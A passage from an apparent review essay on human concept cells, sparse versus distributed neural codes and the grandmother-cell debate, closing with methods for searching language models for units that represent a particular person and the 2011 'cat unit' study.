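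When a concept cell responds to more than one person or thing, they are often associated. The Aniston neuron also responded to a picture of Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*, according to *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*. *A theory of the brain* lists a neuron that responded to the Tower of Pisa and the Eiffel Tower but not to other landmarks, and one that responded to a spider and a snake but not to other animals. *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory* describes a hippocampal neuron that responded to the inside and outside of an aeroplane and to the actor Leslie Nielsen, who starred in the comedy *Airplane!* The same review describes new associations that formed within hours, after researchers paired a picture that triggered a neuron with one that did not.

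The label "Jennifer Aniston neuron" therefore describes the strongest response that researchers happened to find. The neuron may have responded to a small group of people and things that this patient associated with Aniston.

Patients can also influence these cells deliberately. In a 2010 experiment by Cerf and colleagues, described in *Selective visual attention to drive cognitive brain–machine interfaces*, twelve patients looked at two superimposed images, each initially at 50% visibility, and tried to make one fully visible. A computer read the firing of four clusters in the patient's medial temporal lobe and continuously adjusted the mixture to match. Patients succeeded in 596 of 864 trials, or 69%, according to *An extension of the localist representation theory*.

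Both images were equally visible at the start, so the patient's attention must have started the shift toward one of them. After that, the display could have helped, because a more visible target would itself tend to make its neuron fire more. With only four clusters, success also required little more than one cluster firing more or the others firing less. The experiment is good evidence that attention changes the activity of these cells. The researchers never stimulated or silenced the cells, so they didn't test whether changing the cells' activity changes what a person thinks about.

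### How many things one cell responds to

A neuron that responded to one celebrity out of 100 pictures might respond to many things that nobody showed the patient. Let *a* be the share of all the things a person knows that the neuron responds to, and let *n* be the number of different things shown. If the responses are independent of one another, then:

chance of responding to at least one = 1 − (1 − *a*)ⁿ

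chance of responding to exactly one = *n* × *a* × (1 − *a*)ⁿ⁻¹

If *a* is 0.5% and *n* is 100, the neuron has a 39% chance of responding to at least one picture and a 30% chance of responding to exactly one. About 77% of the neurons that respond at all therefore respond to exactly one picture. But if the person knows 10,000 things, each of these neurons responds to about 50 of them.

| Things the neuron responds to, out of 10,000 | Chance of a response to at least one of 100 pictures | Share of responding neurons that respond to exactly one |
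|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 99.5% |
| 20 | 18% | 90% |
| 50 | 39% | 77% |
| 100 | 63% | 58% |

If a neuron that responds to 100 things responds at all, it is therefore still more likely than not to look as if it responds to only one person. If a neuron responds to 50 things and researchers have found one of them, they would need to show about 140 more items to have an even chance of finding a second. The 2005 sessions lasted about 30 minutes each.

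Assuming independence probably understates the problem. If the 50 things a neuron responds to are related, as Aniston and Kudrow are, a set of pictures chosen for variety tends to include at most one of them.

In *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues (2006) worked backward from recorded responses to estimate *a*, using 1,425 clusters from 34 sessions with 11 patients. They began by treating every value of *a* from 0 to 1 as equally likely, calculated how probable each session's responses would be under each value, and applied Bayes' theorem. Their average estimate was 0.54% with a strict threshold of five standard deviations and 1.2% with a looser threshold of three. They concluded that *a* most likely lies between 0.2% and 1%.

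If the medial temporal lobes contain about a billion neurons, the 0.54% figure means that a typical item activates about 5 million of them. If an adult recognises between 10,000 and 30,000 kinds of object, the same percentage means that each neuron responds to roughly 50 to 150 of them.

These figures are rough. Most neurons near an electrode stay silent throughout a session, so researchers never count them, and the pictures show familiar things that may trigger unusually many responses. For both reasons, Waydo and colleagues treat their estimate as an upper bound. But some recorded neurons may have nothing to do with recognising things, and including them lowers the estimate. Leaving out half of the unresponsive clusters raised it from 0.54% to 0.9%.

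The model also assumes that every neuron has the same *a*. For a typical session, it predicted 15.9 responding clusters, but the recordings contained only 7.9. Its prediction for the number of pictures that triggered a response was much closer, at 17.9 compared with 16.4 in the recordings. Waydo and colleagues considered the agreement very good. But if half as many clusters produced nearly as many responses, some neurons must respond to considerably more things than others. The figure of 50 to 150 is better read as an average over a mixed population than as a description of a typical concept cell.

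The same data make it hard to believe that each neuron responds to only one thing, the idea behind the disputed grandmother cell. If each neuron responded to one of 10,000 things, a session with 42 clusters and 88 pictures would turn up a responding cluster about once in every three sessions. Researchers found about eight per session. However, Waydo and colleagues note that these neurons might belong to a system that tracks only the few hundred things a person has recently encountered. Each neuron could then respond to just one or a few of those things, though millions of neurons would still respond to each thing.

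The celebrity argument's first premise should therefore be that some human neurons respond to one famous person out of the hundred or so people and things that researchers showed. This finding doesn't support looking in a language model for a unit that responds to one person and nothing else.

### Whether context changes the response

In rats and monkeys, hippocampal neurons tend to change their responses when the surroundings or the task changes. Rey and colleagues tested whether human concept cells do the same. For each of 21 sessions with nine patients, they chose two people (or, in five sessions, two places) and wrote two short stories about each. In one story, the actor Jackie Chan turned up at the Iguazu waterfalls at Christmas. Patients heard the stories and then retold them from memory, 10 to 15 times.

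Of 737 clusters, 33 responded more to one of the two people or places than to the other. For 32 of these 33, the response did not differ significantly between the two stories. The researchers could analyse 22 of the 33 during retelling, when the patient wasn't looking at a picture of the person. Sixteen still responded differently to the two people or places, and none responded differently to the two stories.

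A study can miss a difference because it is too small, so Rey and colleagues also tested for equivalence. By these tests, the responses to the two stories were the same within a set margin in at least 95% of cases. They also trained a program to identify the person and the story from all the clusters in a session. It was right about the person 84% of the time but about the story only 46% of the time, where chance is 50% for each. One weakness is that both stories used the same picture of the person. The results from retelling partly address this, though they come from fewer neurons.

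People remember where they met someone, so the brain must store context somehow. In *Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context*, Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2026) had patients compare pictures in different contexts. They reported that different groups of neurons represent the content and the context, and that coordinated activity between the groups supports memory for an item in its context. *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, a study of 17 patients, is consistent with this separation. When concept cells became active again during sleep, their activity reflected the content of a newly learned story but not the order of its events.

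Changing the task may have a larger effect than changing the story. Donoghue, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Single neurons in the human medial temporal lobe flexibly shift representations*, reported that neurons can change what they represent between a spatial task and a memory task. The neuroscientist Elizabeth Buffalo suggested to Quanta Magazine that the same cell might act as a concept cell when a person needs one and help with navigation at another time. If so, "concept cell" describes what a neuron is doing during an experiment and may not be a permanent type of neuron.

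### Word meaning in the hippocampus

Experiments in which patients listen to ordinary speech give a different picture. *Polysemanticity in Human Hippocampal Neurons* (Yan and Hayden, 2026) describes recordings of 498 hippocampal neurons in 15 patients who listened to 47 minutes of podcasts (7,346 words). The team could work out which word a patient was hearing from the combined activity of many neurons. The more neurons they included, the better distances between activity patterns matched distances in meaning.

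Individual neurons responded to several unrelated words. The researchers sorted the neurons' activity into 13 groups and compared the words that drove each group most strongly. These words were more similar in meaning than chance would predict in only one group, no more similar in eight, and less similar in four. On a selectivity scale from 0 (a neuron fires equally to all words) to 1 (it fires to a single word), the neurons averaged 0.37, far less selective than the team's simulated concept cells.

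The neurons' responses also depended on context. Each neuron's preferences varied more between stories than within one, significantly so in all 15 patients, but the pattern of similarities among words across the whole population of neurons stayed much the same. About a quarter of the neurons appeared to carry no information about words until the analysis let their response to a word depend on the surrounding words.

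This work is a preprint, and some of the evidence is indirect. For example, the maps of which of 50,000 nouns each neuron responds to most are predictions from a statistical model fitted to the podcast recordings. *A vectorial code for semantics in human hippocampus* (Franch, Mickiewicz and colleagues, 2025), a related conference abstract, also proposes that meaning lies in the joint activity of many neurons, but it comes from the same group, so it is not independent confirmation.

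These results may be compatible with those of Rey and colleagues, because the two teams asked different questions. Rey and colleagues looked for strong responses to two familiar people or places, and found them in about 4% of clusters. Yan and Hayden's team looked for any relation between firing and the meaning of everyday words, in all the neurons they recorded. A population could contain a few highly selective neurons while the rest respond broadly. The studies also define "context" differently. For Rey and colleagues it is the story around a picture, while for Yan and Hayden's team it includes the words just before the one being heard.

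These differences don't fully resolve the conflict. Rey and colleagues found no sign of the story in the combined activity of all their clusters, including those that didn't respond to either person. Recording the same neurons during both tasks would show whether the difference in tasks explains the conflict.

Results from other tasks and regions are also mixed. *Distributed Temporal Coding of Visual Memory Categories in Human Hippocampal Neurons*, based on 721 neurons in 24 people, found that information about five picture categories was spread over many neurons. *Semantic encoding during language comprehension at single-cell resolution* (2024) reported neurons in the left prefrontal cortex, outside the medial temporal lobe, that responded selectively to particular word meanings. How selective human neurons appear depends heavily on the region, task and measure, so a sound argument about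 networks has to specify all three.

### What the cells are for

Concept cells fire about 300 milliseconds after a picture appears, which Quanta Magazine describes as too slow for object recognition. Quian Quiroga and colleagues note that people who have lost parts of the medial temporal lobe on both sides generally have no trouble perceiving images. The brain therefore probably does not use these cells to work out what is in a picture.

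The evidence for a role in memory is better. Quanta Magazine reports that concept cells stay active for several seconds while a person holds something in mind, and that in a 2024 study, items were more likely to pass into long-term memory when the cells were active. Their firing also correlated with patients' ability to remember where an object had been. In another experiment, cells that had responded to "Shrek" became active again at the pronoun "he" when it referred to the film character. *Neuronal allocation and sparse coding of episodic memories in the human hippocampus* found signs that few neurons represented each item, but these signs appeared only in the hippocampus and only for items that patients later remembered.

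This favours the celebrity argument's bridging premise about storing new memories over the one about recognising people. But even the link to memory rests almost entirely on correlations. These neurons are active when a person remembers something, but the memory might survive without them. In announcing Bausch and colleagues' results, the University of Bonn (2026) said an important next step is to deliberately disrupt the interaction between content and context neurons and see whether the person can still retrieve the right memory.

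## What distributed representation implies for evidence from single cells

A neuron that responds to one celebrity could come from a brain that keeps a separate cell, or group of cells, for each person, or from one in which every cell helps to represent many people. Recording a few cells may not distinguish between these codes, because a code is a property of the whole population.

### Local, sparse and dense codes

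The table shows three ways for six units to represent the six main characters of *Friends*. Each digit stands for one unit, with 1 for active and 0 for silent.

| Character | Local | Sparse distributed | Dense distributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rachel | 1 0 0 0 0 0 | 1 1 0 0 0 0 | 1 1 0 1 0 0 |
| Ross | 0 1 0 0 0 0 | 0 1 1 0 0 0 | 0 1 1 0 1 0 |
| Monica | 0 0 1 0 0 0 | 0 0 1 1 0 0 | 0 0 1 1 0 1 |
| Chandler | 0 0 0 1 0 0 | 0 0 0 1 1 0 | 1 0 0 1 1 0 |
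| Joey | 0 0 0 0 1 0 | 0 0 0 0 1 1 | 0 1 0 0 1 1 |
| Phoebe | 0 0 0 0 0 1 | 1 0 0 0 0 1 | 1 0 1 0 0 1 |

The local code gives each character its own unit, while the two distributed codes represent each character as a pattern across shared units. A distributed code is sparse if only a small share of its units is active for any one item and dense if a large share is, with no fixed boundary between the two. The sparse code in the table uses a third of its units for each character because it has only six, whereas Waydo and colleagues estimated a share of 1% or less for the human medial temporal lobe.

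Distributed codes can represent far more items than local codes with the same number of units. With 100 units, a local code can represent 100 items, patterns of five active units can represent about 75 million, and patterns of 50 active units about 10²⁹. Hinton and colleagues explain this by the information each unit carries. If an on-off unit is active with probability *p*, it carries −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits on average. This is 1 bit for a unit active half the time and about 0.0015 bits for a unit active for one item in 10,000.

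Broadly tuned units can also be more precise as a group than narrowly tuned ones. Suppose 1,000 units must represent the position of a dot in a square of side 1. A local code would divide the square into 1,000 tiles, one per unit, and could distinguish about 32 positions along a line across the square. Hinton and colleagues describe an alternative, coarse coding, in which each unit responds to a circular zone that overlaps with others. The pattern of active units changes whenever the dot enters or leaves a zone. If the zones have a radius of 0.05, the line crosses about 100 of them, which gives about 200 distinguishable positions. Doubling the radius doubles the number of positions, although each active unit then narrows down the dot's position less. Coarse coding works only if there are few dots at once and if neighbouring positions, which activate nearly the same units, require similar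 responses.

Whether a code is local also depends on the items in question, as Plaut and McClelland point out in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*. Their example is a model of reading with one layer of units for letters and another for words. The letter layer is local for letters, because each letter in each position has its own unit, but it is distributed for words, because "time" activates four letter units that each help to represent other words too. A claim that the brain uses a local code is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which items the code is local for.

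Sparseness and selectivity are also different properties. A code is sparse if each item activates few units, and a unit is selective if few items activate it. Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2015), in *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information*, warn that one can occur without the other. If 2 units out of 100 respond to everything and the other 98 never respond, every item activates only 2% of the units, but no active unit is selective. The average share of units that an item activates always equals the average share of items that activate a unit, because both count the same activations, but this average can hide large differences between units. Willmore, Mazer and Gallant (2011), in *Sparse coding in striate and extrastriate visual cortex*, note that theoretical and experimental studies have used different definitions of "sparse", so a reader has to check which one a study measured.

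### Response, readout and use

People often take a recording of a selective cell to settle three questions at once: what the cell responds to, what an observer can infer from its activity, and what the rest of the system uses that activity for.

Recordings from a single cell most directly show how it responds, but only to the items that researchers presented. Whether an observer can identify a person from the cell's activity depends on who the alternatives are. A cell that identifies Clinton among 100 people may not identify him among everyone the patient knows. How the brain uses the activity depends on the cell's outgoing connections, which the recordings of concept cells do not reveal.

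Thomas and French (2016), in *Grandmother cells*, use an imaginary food machine to show that a unit's activity can predict a network's output without helping to produce it. The network takes a customer's medical measurements and serves pie, salad, noodles or steak. An extra unit turns on a light whose colour matches the meal, but the unit has no connection to the parts that serve the food. An observer could predict every meal from the light, but removing the unit would not change which meal is served.

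They argue that highly selective neurons in the brain may be much like the light. Their main evidence comes from recordings of 219 neurons in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, a region that helps recognise objects, while the animal sorted pictures into trees and other things. A computer program used the neurons' activity to judge whether the monkey had seen a tree, and was right 83% of the time. Leaving out the 57 neurons that responded only to trees or only to other things made no significant difference, but leaving out 49 neurons that responded to both and preferred one made the program much worse.

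The researchers removed the selective neurons only from the analysis, so the result shows that the program could do without them. The monkey's brain may read its neurons differently. The selective neurons were also poor candidates for tree cells, because none of them responded to every picture in its preferred category.

Thomas and French add that they know of no patient who lost the ability to recognise one familiar person and nobody else. If a few neurons in one place were essential for recognising someone's grandmother, they would expect small injuries to produce such cases. But the lack of known cases counts against a small cluster of essential cells more than against selective cells in general. If each person activates millions of neurons, as Waydo and colleagues estimated, and those neurons are scattered among neurons for other people, no ordinary injury would remove all of them and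 spare the rest. Thomas and French reply that the brain tends to group neurons with similar preferences, citing evidence from the visual and auditory cortex, but most concept cells have been found in the medial temporal lobe.

### Selective-looking units in a random code

A hypothetical population of 10,000 units and 10,000 items shows how easily a distributed code produces units that look selective. Every item has a random value on every unit, drawn from a normal distribution. A unit fires for an item only if the value is more than 2.58 standard deviations above the mean, which has a probability of about 0.5%. Each item therefore activates about 50 units, and each unit fires for about 50 items that have nothing in common.

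Suppose an experimenter shows the population 100 of the items. By the sampling calculation for concept cells, about 3,000 units fire for exactly one of them. If all photographs of the same person count as one item, the experimenter could retest any of these units with new photographs of the person it fired for, mixed with the same other items, and get the same result every time. The unit would look like a cell for that person, though it also fires for about 49 items outside the 100.

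The three questions now have different answers. The unit's responses look selective. An observer who sees only this unit can identify the person among the 100 items but not among all 10,000. An observer who sees the whole population can identify any item almost perfectly, because two items share only 0.25 active units on average. Silencing the unit would barely affect a system that uses the whole pattern, because it would remove only one of the 50 units active for this person and one from each of the 49 other items that activate it.

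The example also depends on whether the units or the experimenter applies the threshold. If the units themselves stay silent below 2.58 standard deviations, the code is sparse. If they pass on their full range of values and only the experimenter ignores the smaller ones, the code is dense, because every unit contributes something to every item. A strict statistical test can therefore make a dense code look sparse. The Aniston neuron was nearly silent for most other pictures, so a strict test alone cannot explain its selectivity, but the problem may affect cells with less clear selectivity.

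Real items are not random. Lehky, Tanaka and Sereno explain in *Pseudosparse neural coding in the visual system of primates* that studies measuring sparseness in a population usually assume that each picture activates a different random set of neurons. If the responses to different pictures are correlated, they can look statistically like a sparse code. For concept cells, the random population is therefore a reasonable guide to what can happen by chance, but not a model of the hippocampus.

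### Concepts as directions

Information can also be present when no unit looks selective. Suppose one unit represents concept A and another represents concept B. On a graph whose axes are the two units' activities, A lies at (1, 0) and B at (0, 1). Now rotate both points by 45 degrees about the origin.

| | Before rotation: unit 1 | Before rotation: unit 2 | After rotation: unit 1 | After rotation: unit 2 |
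|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept A | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Concept B | 0 | 1 | −0.71 | 0.71 |

Before the rotation, each unit responds to one concept. After it, both units respond to both concepts with equal strength, and only the sign of unit 1's response differs between the concepts. The rotation loses no information, because 0.71 × unit 1 + 0.71 × unit 2 gives 1 for A and 0 for B, and −0.71 × unit 1 + 0.71 × unit 2 gives 0 for A and 1 for B. A weighted combination of units that represents a concept in this way is called a direction. Units in the next layer already compute weighted sums, so they can read a concept from a direction as easily as from a single unit.

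If networks computed only weighted sums, a concept would have no reason to line up with one unit. A nonlinear function changes this because it acts on each unit separately. A common one replaces negative values with zero. If A and B are both present at strength 1, the units' values after the rotation are (0, 1.41), which the function does not change. If B alone is present at strength 2, the values are (−1.41, 1.41), and the function turns them into (0, 1.41) as well, so the next layer can no longer distinguish the two cases. Without the rotation, the values would be (1, 1) and (0, 2), and the function would change neither.

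Single units can therefore matter, and training may favor giving an important concept its own unit. The same reasoning applies to neurons, because they cannot fire at a negative rate. The strength of this pressure depends on the system. A large enough bias could keep the values positive, and some parts of an artificial network pass their values on without applying such a function to each unit.

### More concepts than units

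A space with two units has room for only two perpendicular directions, but a network can also use directions that are not quite perpendicular. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (Longon, Klindt and Khosla, 2025) describes the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a population of neurons can represent more features than it has neurons if each neuron helps represent several of them. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) treats superposition as a question for both neuroscience and AI.

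In the smallest interesting case, two units represent three concepts, spaced evenly around a circle at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). We can measure how much of a concept is present by multiplying each unit's value by the concept's coordinate for that unit and adding the results. If only the first concept is present, the measurement is 1 for that concept and −0.5 for each of the others. Replacing negative values with zero gives 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. If two concepts are present together, the measurement for each is only 0.5. If all three are present, the units' values cancel to zero. Superposition therefore depends on concepts being sparse, meaning that few of them occur at the same time.

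Small networks learn this arrangement when it lowers their training loss. One example is a network trained to compress five features into two units and then restore them. If the features occur often, the network keeps the two most important ones and drops the rest. If they are rare enough, it stores all five, spaced evenly around a circle, with some interference between them.

Larger populations can store many more concepts. In a space with 10,000 units, two random directions are nearly perpendicular, so a concept on one typically raises or lowers a measurement of the other by only about 0.01. Suppose the units store 100,000 concepts and 100 of them are present at once. The interference on any measurement is then about 0.1, compared with 1 for a concept that is present, so a threshold of 0.5 would almost always give the right answer. With 10,000 concepts present at once, the interference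 would be about 1 and the scheme would fail.

In a network with distributed representations, each unit contributes a little to thousands of concepts, and the network represents each person as a direction in activation space rather than with a single unit. If the brain used superposition, we would expect to find neurons like the hippocampal ones in Yan and Hayden's recordings, which responded to several unrelated words. These neurons are weak evidence for superposition, because neurons could respond to unrelated words for other reasons.

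### Mixed selectivity

One of these other reasons is that cells that respond to combinations of features can be useful. A neuron has mixed selectivity if its response depends on several features at once, such as which object an animal saw and what it has to do next. Such neurons occur in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys, for example.

Hinton and colleagues gave a small example of why a system might need units between its input and output. In their example, the words of a language start with *w* or *l*, continue with *i* or *e* and end in *g*. "Wig" and "leg" are words, but "weg" and "lig" are not. A network has one unit for each letter, connected directly to a decision unit that should switch on only for words. The weights from *w* and *i* must together exceed the decision unit's threshold, and so must those from *l* and *e*, so the four weights must add up to more than twice the threshold.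 But *w* with *e* must stay below the threshold, and so must *l* with *i*, so the same four weights must also add up to less than twice the threshold, which is impossible.

We can solve the problem by adding one unit that responds only to *w* followed by *i*, and another that responds only to *l* followed by *e*. These units have nonlinear mixed selectivity, because each unit's response to its pair is not the sum of its responses to the individual letters. A neuron that adds up separate contributions also has mixed selectivity, but it wouldn't solve the problem. However, the number of combinations grows too quickly for a system to have a cell for each one.

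Researchers can easily misread a mixed neuron. If every test string had *i* in the middle, the *w*-followed-by-*i* unit would look like a detector for *w*, and researchers would discover the error only by varying the second letter. Plaut and McClelland mention a real case in the rodent hippocampus, where the same neuron can respond to completely different locations in two very similar environments. Rey and colleagues ran the right kind of test for concept cells when they put the same person into two stories. They found little change, but two stories are a small sample of contexts.

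### The dispute over grandmother cells

The neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski proposed in 1967 that single neurons respond to complex things such as faces, and two years later Jerry Lettvin called such neurons grandmother cells. Most researchers came to treat the idea as a joke or a mistake. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers revived it in *On the biological plausibility of grandmother cells* (2009), arguing that neuroscience had not ruled out local codes and that evidence of selective neurons fits them well.

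Much of the disagreement comes from how "grandmother cell" is defined. *An extension of the localist representation theory* collects several definitions. Charles Gross defines it as a cell that responds only to a single percept or concept. Bowers defines it as a neuron that "codes for one familiar thing" and does not directly contribute to representing anything else. Under Bowers's definition, a person may have many cells for the same grandmother, and each may still respond weakly to similar things, so a cell for Oprah Winfrey could respond weakly to Whoopi Goldberg and still qualify.

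Plaut and McClelland replied in 2010 that Bowers never explained what "codes for" means. They suggested that the phrase concerns where the system keeps its knowledge. In their reading model, the knowledge that "time" is a word lies only in the connections of the unit for "time", so removing the unit removes that knowledge. But all the evidence Bowers cited was about activity, not connections. In one study Plaut and McClelland cite, one neuron out of 850 responded strongly to one of 27 faces. A defender of local codes would say the other 849 neurons coded for faces outside the set, but then the selective neuron might also have responded to faces outside the set.

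Plaut and McClelland also rejected his suggestion that the 50 to 150 things estimated for each concept cell might all be pictures of one person. The estimate concerns the share of distinct things a neuron responds to, and the lowest plausible share was 0.2%. If each neuron responded to only one thing, there could be at most 1/0.002 = 500 things, which they call far too few. They are right if the cells cover everything a person can recognise, but the argument is less decisive if the cells cover only what a person has encountered recently, a possibility Waydo and colleagues had left open.

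Their deepest objection is that it is unclear what counts as one thing with its own cell. A grandmother is an easy case, but people also recognise pieces of toast they have never seen before. A cell for a new piece could not exist yet, so recognising it must depend on experience with other toast. A single cell for toast in general would not distinguish white toast from brown, which sometimes matters. If every past piece has its own cell and all these cells help to recognise the next piece, the knowledge is spread over many cells, which is a distributed code.

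Rodrigo Quian Quiroga, who led the 2005 recordings, also joined the debate, with Kreiman, in *Measuring sparseness in the brain* (2010). They praised Bowers for bringing psychological models and neurophysiology together, but defended a sparse distributed code, in which each cell responds to few things but more than one. *The Value of Failure in Science* quotes a report that Quian Quiroga does not regard the cells he recorded as grandmother cells, at least as originally conceived.

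Bowers, in *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*, answers that his critics keep rejecting a theory nobody holds. His theory covers only familiar categories, so it requires no cell for a particular tulip unless someone can tell that tulip from others. A general tulip cell would identify a tulip by firing above some threshold, and cells at other levels of the visual system could account for how a particular tulip looks. He dismisses a 2017 study by Chang and Tsao that found no cells in monkeys for individual faces. The faces were human and unfamiliar to the animals, so his theory predicted no such cells.

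This deals with the complaint that the brain has too few neurons for every possible experience, but it also makes the theory hard to test by recording alone. In the random population described above, each unit has its highest value for one item, so anyone could set a threshold just high enough to make the unit fire only for that item. All 10,000 units would then pass as grandmother cells, although the code is random. One sign of the mistake would be that about 37% of the items are not the highest-valued item for any unit, whereas a local code needs a unit for every familiar item. Otherwise, the difference between a local and a distributed code depends on whether later stages respond to a single unit crossing its threshold or to the whole pattern.

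### The case for local codes

Asim Roy's *An extension of the localist representation theory* goes further than Bowers and argues that the brain uses such cells widely. His evidence includes human neurons that respond to categories such as animals, faces or houses, and "nest cells" in mice that fire when the animal sees a nest or a bed in any location. He thinks such cells save work because, when one cell summarises a pattern spread over hundreds of thousands of others, other parts of the brain can use the summary without interpreting the pattern again.

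A cell that responds to animals is a local representation only of the category. It is part of a distributed representation of individual animals, since it fires for both dogs and horses and something else must distinguish them. Counting category cells as grandmother cells therefore makes the theory easier to confirm and less informative. Roy (2020), in a commentary also titled *The Value of Failure in Science*, disputes the view that grandmother cells are a failed idea.

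*The Theory of Localist Representation and of a Purely Abstract Cognitive System* challenges distributed codes more directly. Some supporters of distributed codes hold that sparse codes generalise poorly, so the cortex should use dense ones to learn abstract concepts. According to this paper, nobody has found a dense code in the brain, and a small subset of neurons often carries nearly all the information in a recorded population. Even if that is true, it supports sparse distributed codes as much as local ones. The claim is also disputed. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* describes responses in the visual cortex as distributed rather than strongly sparse, with some neurons carrying information by firing less as well as more.

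Plaut and McClelland deny that their approach requires dense codes. They argue that networks learn whatever code suits the task. Tasks in which similar inputs need similar outputs tend to produce denser activity, because overlapping patterns let the network generalise. Recognising words or faces tends to produce sparser activity, because similar inputs can need very different outputs and overlap would cause confusion. If they are right, a selective code in one part of the brain is weak evidence about the code in other parts, and even weaker evidence about the code in a network trained on another task.

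The brain may also use several codes together. Collins and Jin (2006) calculated in *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain* that grandmother cells can be efficient, contrary to the general impression, but only alongside cells that use a distributed code for the input. *Grandmother Cells and Distributed Representations* suggests that the regions feeding the hippocampus might contain both highly distributed and highly local codes.

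### Holding several items at once

Bowers and his colleagues also asked why a network might learn selective units. In *Neural networks learn highly selective representations* (2014), they trained a recurrent network, with no selective units built in, to hold words in short-term memory. When it had to hold one word at a time, each unit came to respond to many words. When it had to hold several at once, some units came to respond to a single word, as Neuroscience News' *Why Do Some Neurons Respond Selectively to Words, Objects and Faces?* reports.

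Their explanation is the superposition catastrophe, in which several items active together produce an ambiguous pattern. This is distinct from storing more concepts than units. In the sparse code in the *Friends* table, Rachel, Monica and Joey together activate each of the six units once. Ross, Chandler and Phoebe do too, so the pattern doesn't show which three are present. In the local code, each group activates its own three units, so the two groups can't be confused.

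Bowers and colleagues later tested whether selective units can also handle new words. They combined 10 opening sounds, 10 vowels and 10 closing sounds to make 1,000 possible words. They trained one network with 200 intermediate units on lists drawn from 30 of these words, and an identical network on lists drawn from 300. Both learned to recall lists of six familiar words about half the time. On new words, the network trained on 30 words failed almost completely, while the one trained on 300 did very well. By examining the units and removing them one at a time, they found that the network that succeeded with new words had learned local codes. This challenges the common view that generalisation depends on distributed codes.

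These experiments are the best evidence that selective units can solve a computational problem rather than being just an accident of biology. The celebrity argument can therefore rest on the premise that a system which has to represent several people at once may develop units for individual people. This premise links brains to artificial networks better than the shared name "neural network" does.

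But the need to hold several items does not always produce selective units. An earlier model by Botvinick and Plaut, which the 2015 paper describes, could recall lists of familiar letters with a distributed code. Selective units may also have been easier to learn in the later networks because those networks received and produced words through units that each stood for one sound.

Sparse distributed codes can also avoid the catastrophe if they have enough units. In the random population of 10,000 units, holding ten items at once activates about 5% of the units. Any other item would have only two or three of its 50 units active by chance, so a simple count would show that it is absent. The small table fails because it has only six units. A language model has thousands of units in each layer, so it could distinguish many people without a separate unit for any of them. Garagnani (2024), in *On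 the ability of standard and brain-constrained deep neural networks*, argues that ordinary feed-forward networks, where signals travel in only one direction, cannot keep several concepts active at once. If so, the need for selective units would not arise in them in the same way, but this is a position paper and the claim needs tests on particular networks.

### What a concept cell rules out

A reliable concept cell like the Aniston neuron cannot belong to a dense code in which each item activates a random half of the units, at least for the kinds of picture that researchers showed. In such a code, the chance that a unit responds to exactly one of 100 items is less than one in 10²⁷. The cell's neighbours could still belong to a dense code, since a population can mix selective and broadly tuned cells. The neuron that responded to Halle Berry's face and written name shows that some neurons in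 the medial temporal lobe receive information that the brain has already combined from different kinds of input.

A recording of a cell responding to a particular person does not show that the cell is dedicated to that person, because a sparse distributed code would produce the same recording. The recording alone also does not show that the brain needs the cell to recognise or remember the person.

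Distributed representation would leave a gap in the celebrity argument even if a language model represented people exactly as the medial temporal lobe does. If that code is sparse and distributed, a search of the model would find units that respond to one celebrity in a test of 100 items but to many other things in a test of 10,000. If the model used the same code after a rotation, the search might find no selective units, although a weighted sum of unit activations could still recover every person. The search could therefore miss a representation of Clinton, and even if it found a Clinton unit, that would not show that the model uses the unit.

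## Looking for concept cells in artificial networks

The celebrity argument ends in a claim about a program, which researchers can test far more thoroughly than a claim about a patient's brain. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, points out that they can observe every unit and connection at once, and can change the activity, the connections or the training. They also can't blame a puzzling result on a region that the electrodes missed. But they still have to decide what to measure, and many of the conflicting results below come from that decision.

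### How to run the test

Suppose the claim is that a language model has a unit for Bill Clinton.

1. Choose the stimuli. They should include sentences that name Clinton, sentences that describe him without his name, and near misses such as Hillary Clinton, other presidents and the town of Clinton, Iowa. Without the near misses, a unit for the word "Clinton" would look like a unit for the man. The set should also cover thousands of other people and things, since a small set makes units look more selective than they are.
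2. Choose a measure of selectivity before looking at the results, and say what score would count as success.
3. Compare the best score with chance. With five Clinton sentences and five others, an irrelevant unit ranks all the Clinton sentences on top once in 252 tries. If a model has 100,000 such units, about 400 of them will pass by luck. The remedies are to retest the winners on new sentences, to repeat the search with shuffled labels, and to run it on an untrained network of the same design.
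4. Look for directions as well as units. The usual tool is a linear probe, a weighted sum of all the units in a layer, with weights fitted to separate Clinton sentences from the rest. The probe needs the same checks against chance, because it has many more ways to fit the data than a single unit has.
5. Intervene. Ablate the unit or direction by fixing it at zero or at its average value, then ask the model about Clinton and about other people. Then amplify it and see whether Clinton turns up where he doesn't belong. If neither changes the model's answers, the unit may carry information about Clinton that the model doesn't use, or other units may carry the same information.

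Few studies have done all five. The best-known early result covers the first three.

### The cat unit

Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011), in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, tested whether a network could develop a face detector without being told which pictures contained faces. They cite the idea of grandmother neurons as their inspiration. Their network had nine layers and a billion adjustable connections, and training took three days on 1,000 machines. The training data were 10 million unlabelled still images, each from a different YouTube video. They trained the network to reconstruct each image from its own internal activity, with a penalty that favoured sparse activity.

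They then tested every unit as a detector. For faces, they used 37,000 images, of which 13,026 showed a face. They tried 20 thresholds for each unit and kept the most accurate. They did the same for cat faces and human bodies.

| Detector | Faces | Cat faces | Human bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering "no" every time | 64.8% | 64.8% | 64.8% |
| Best unit before training | 67.0% | 66.0% | 66.5% |
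| Best of 100,000 simple image filters | 74.0% | 67.8% | 68.1% |
| Best unit after training | 81.7% | 74.6% | 76.8% |

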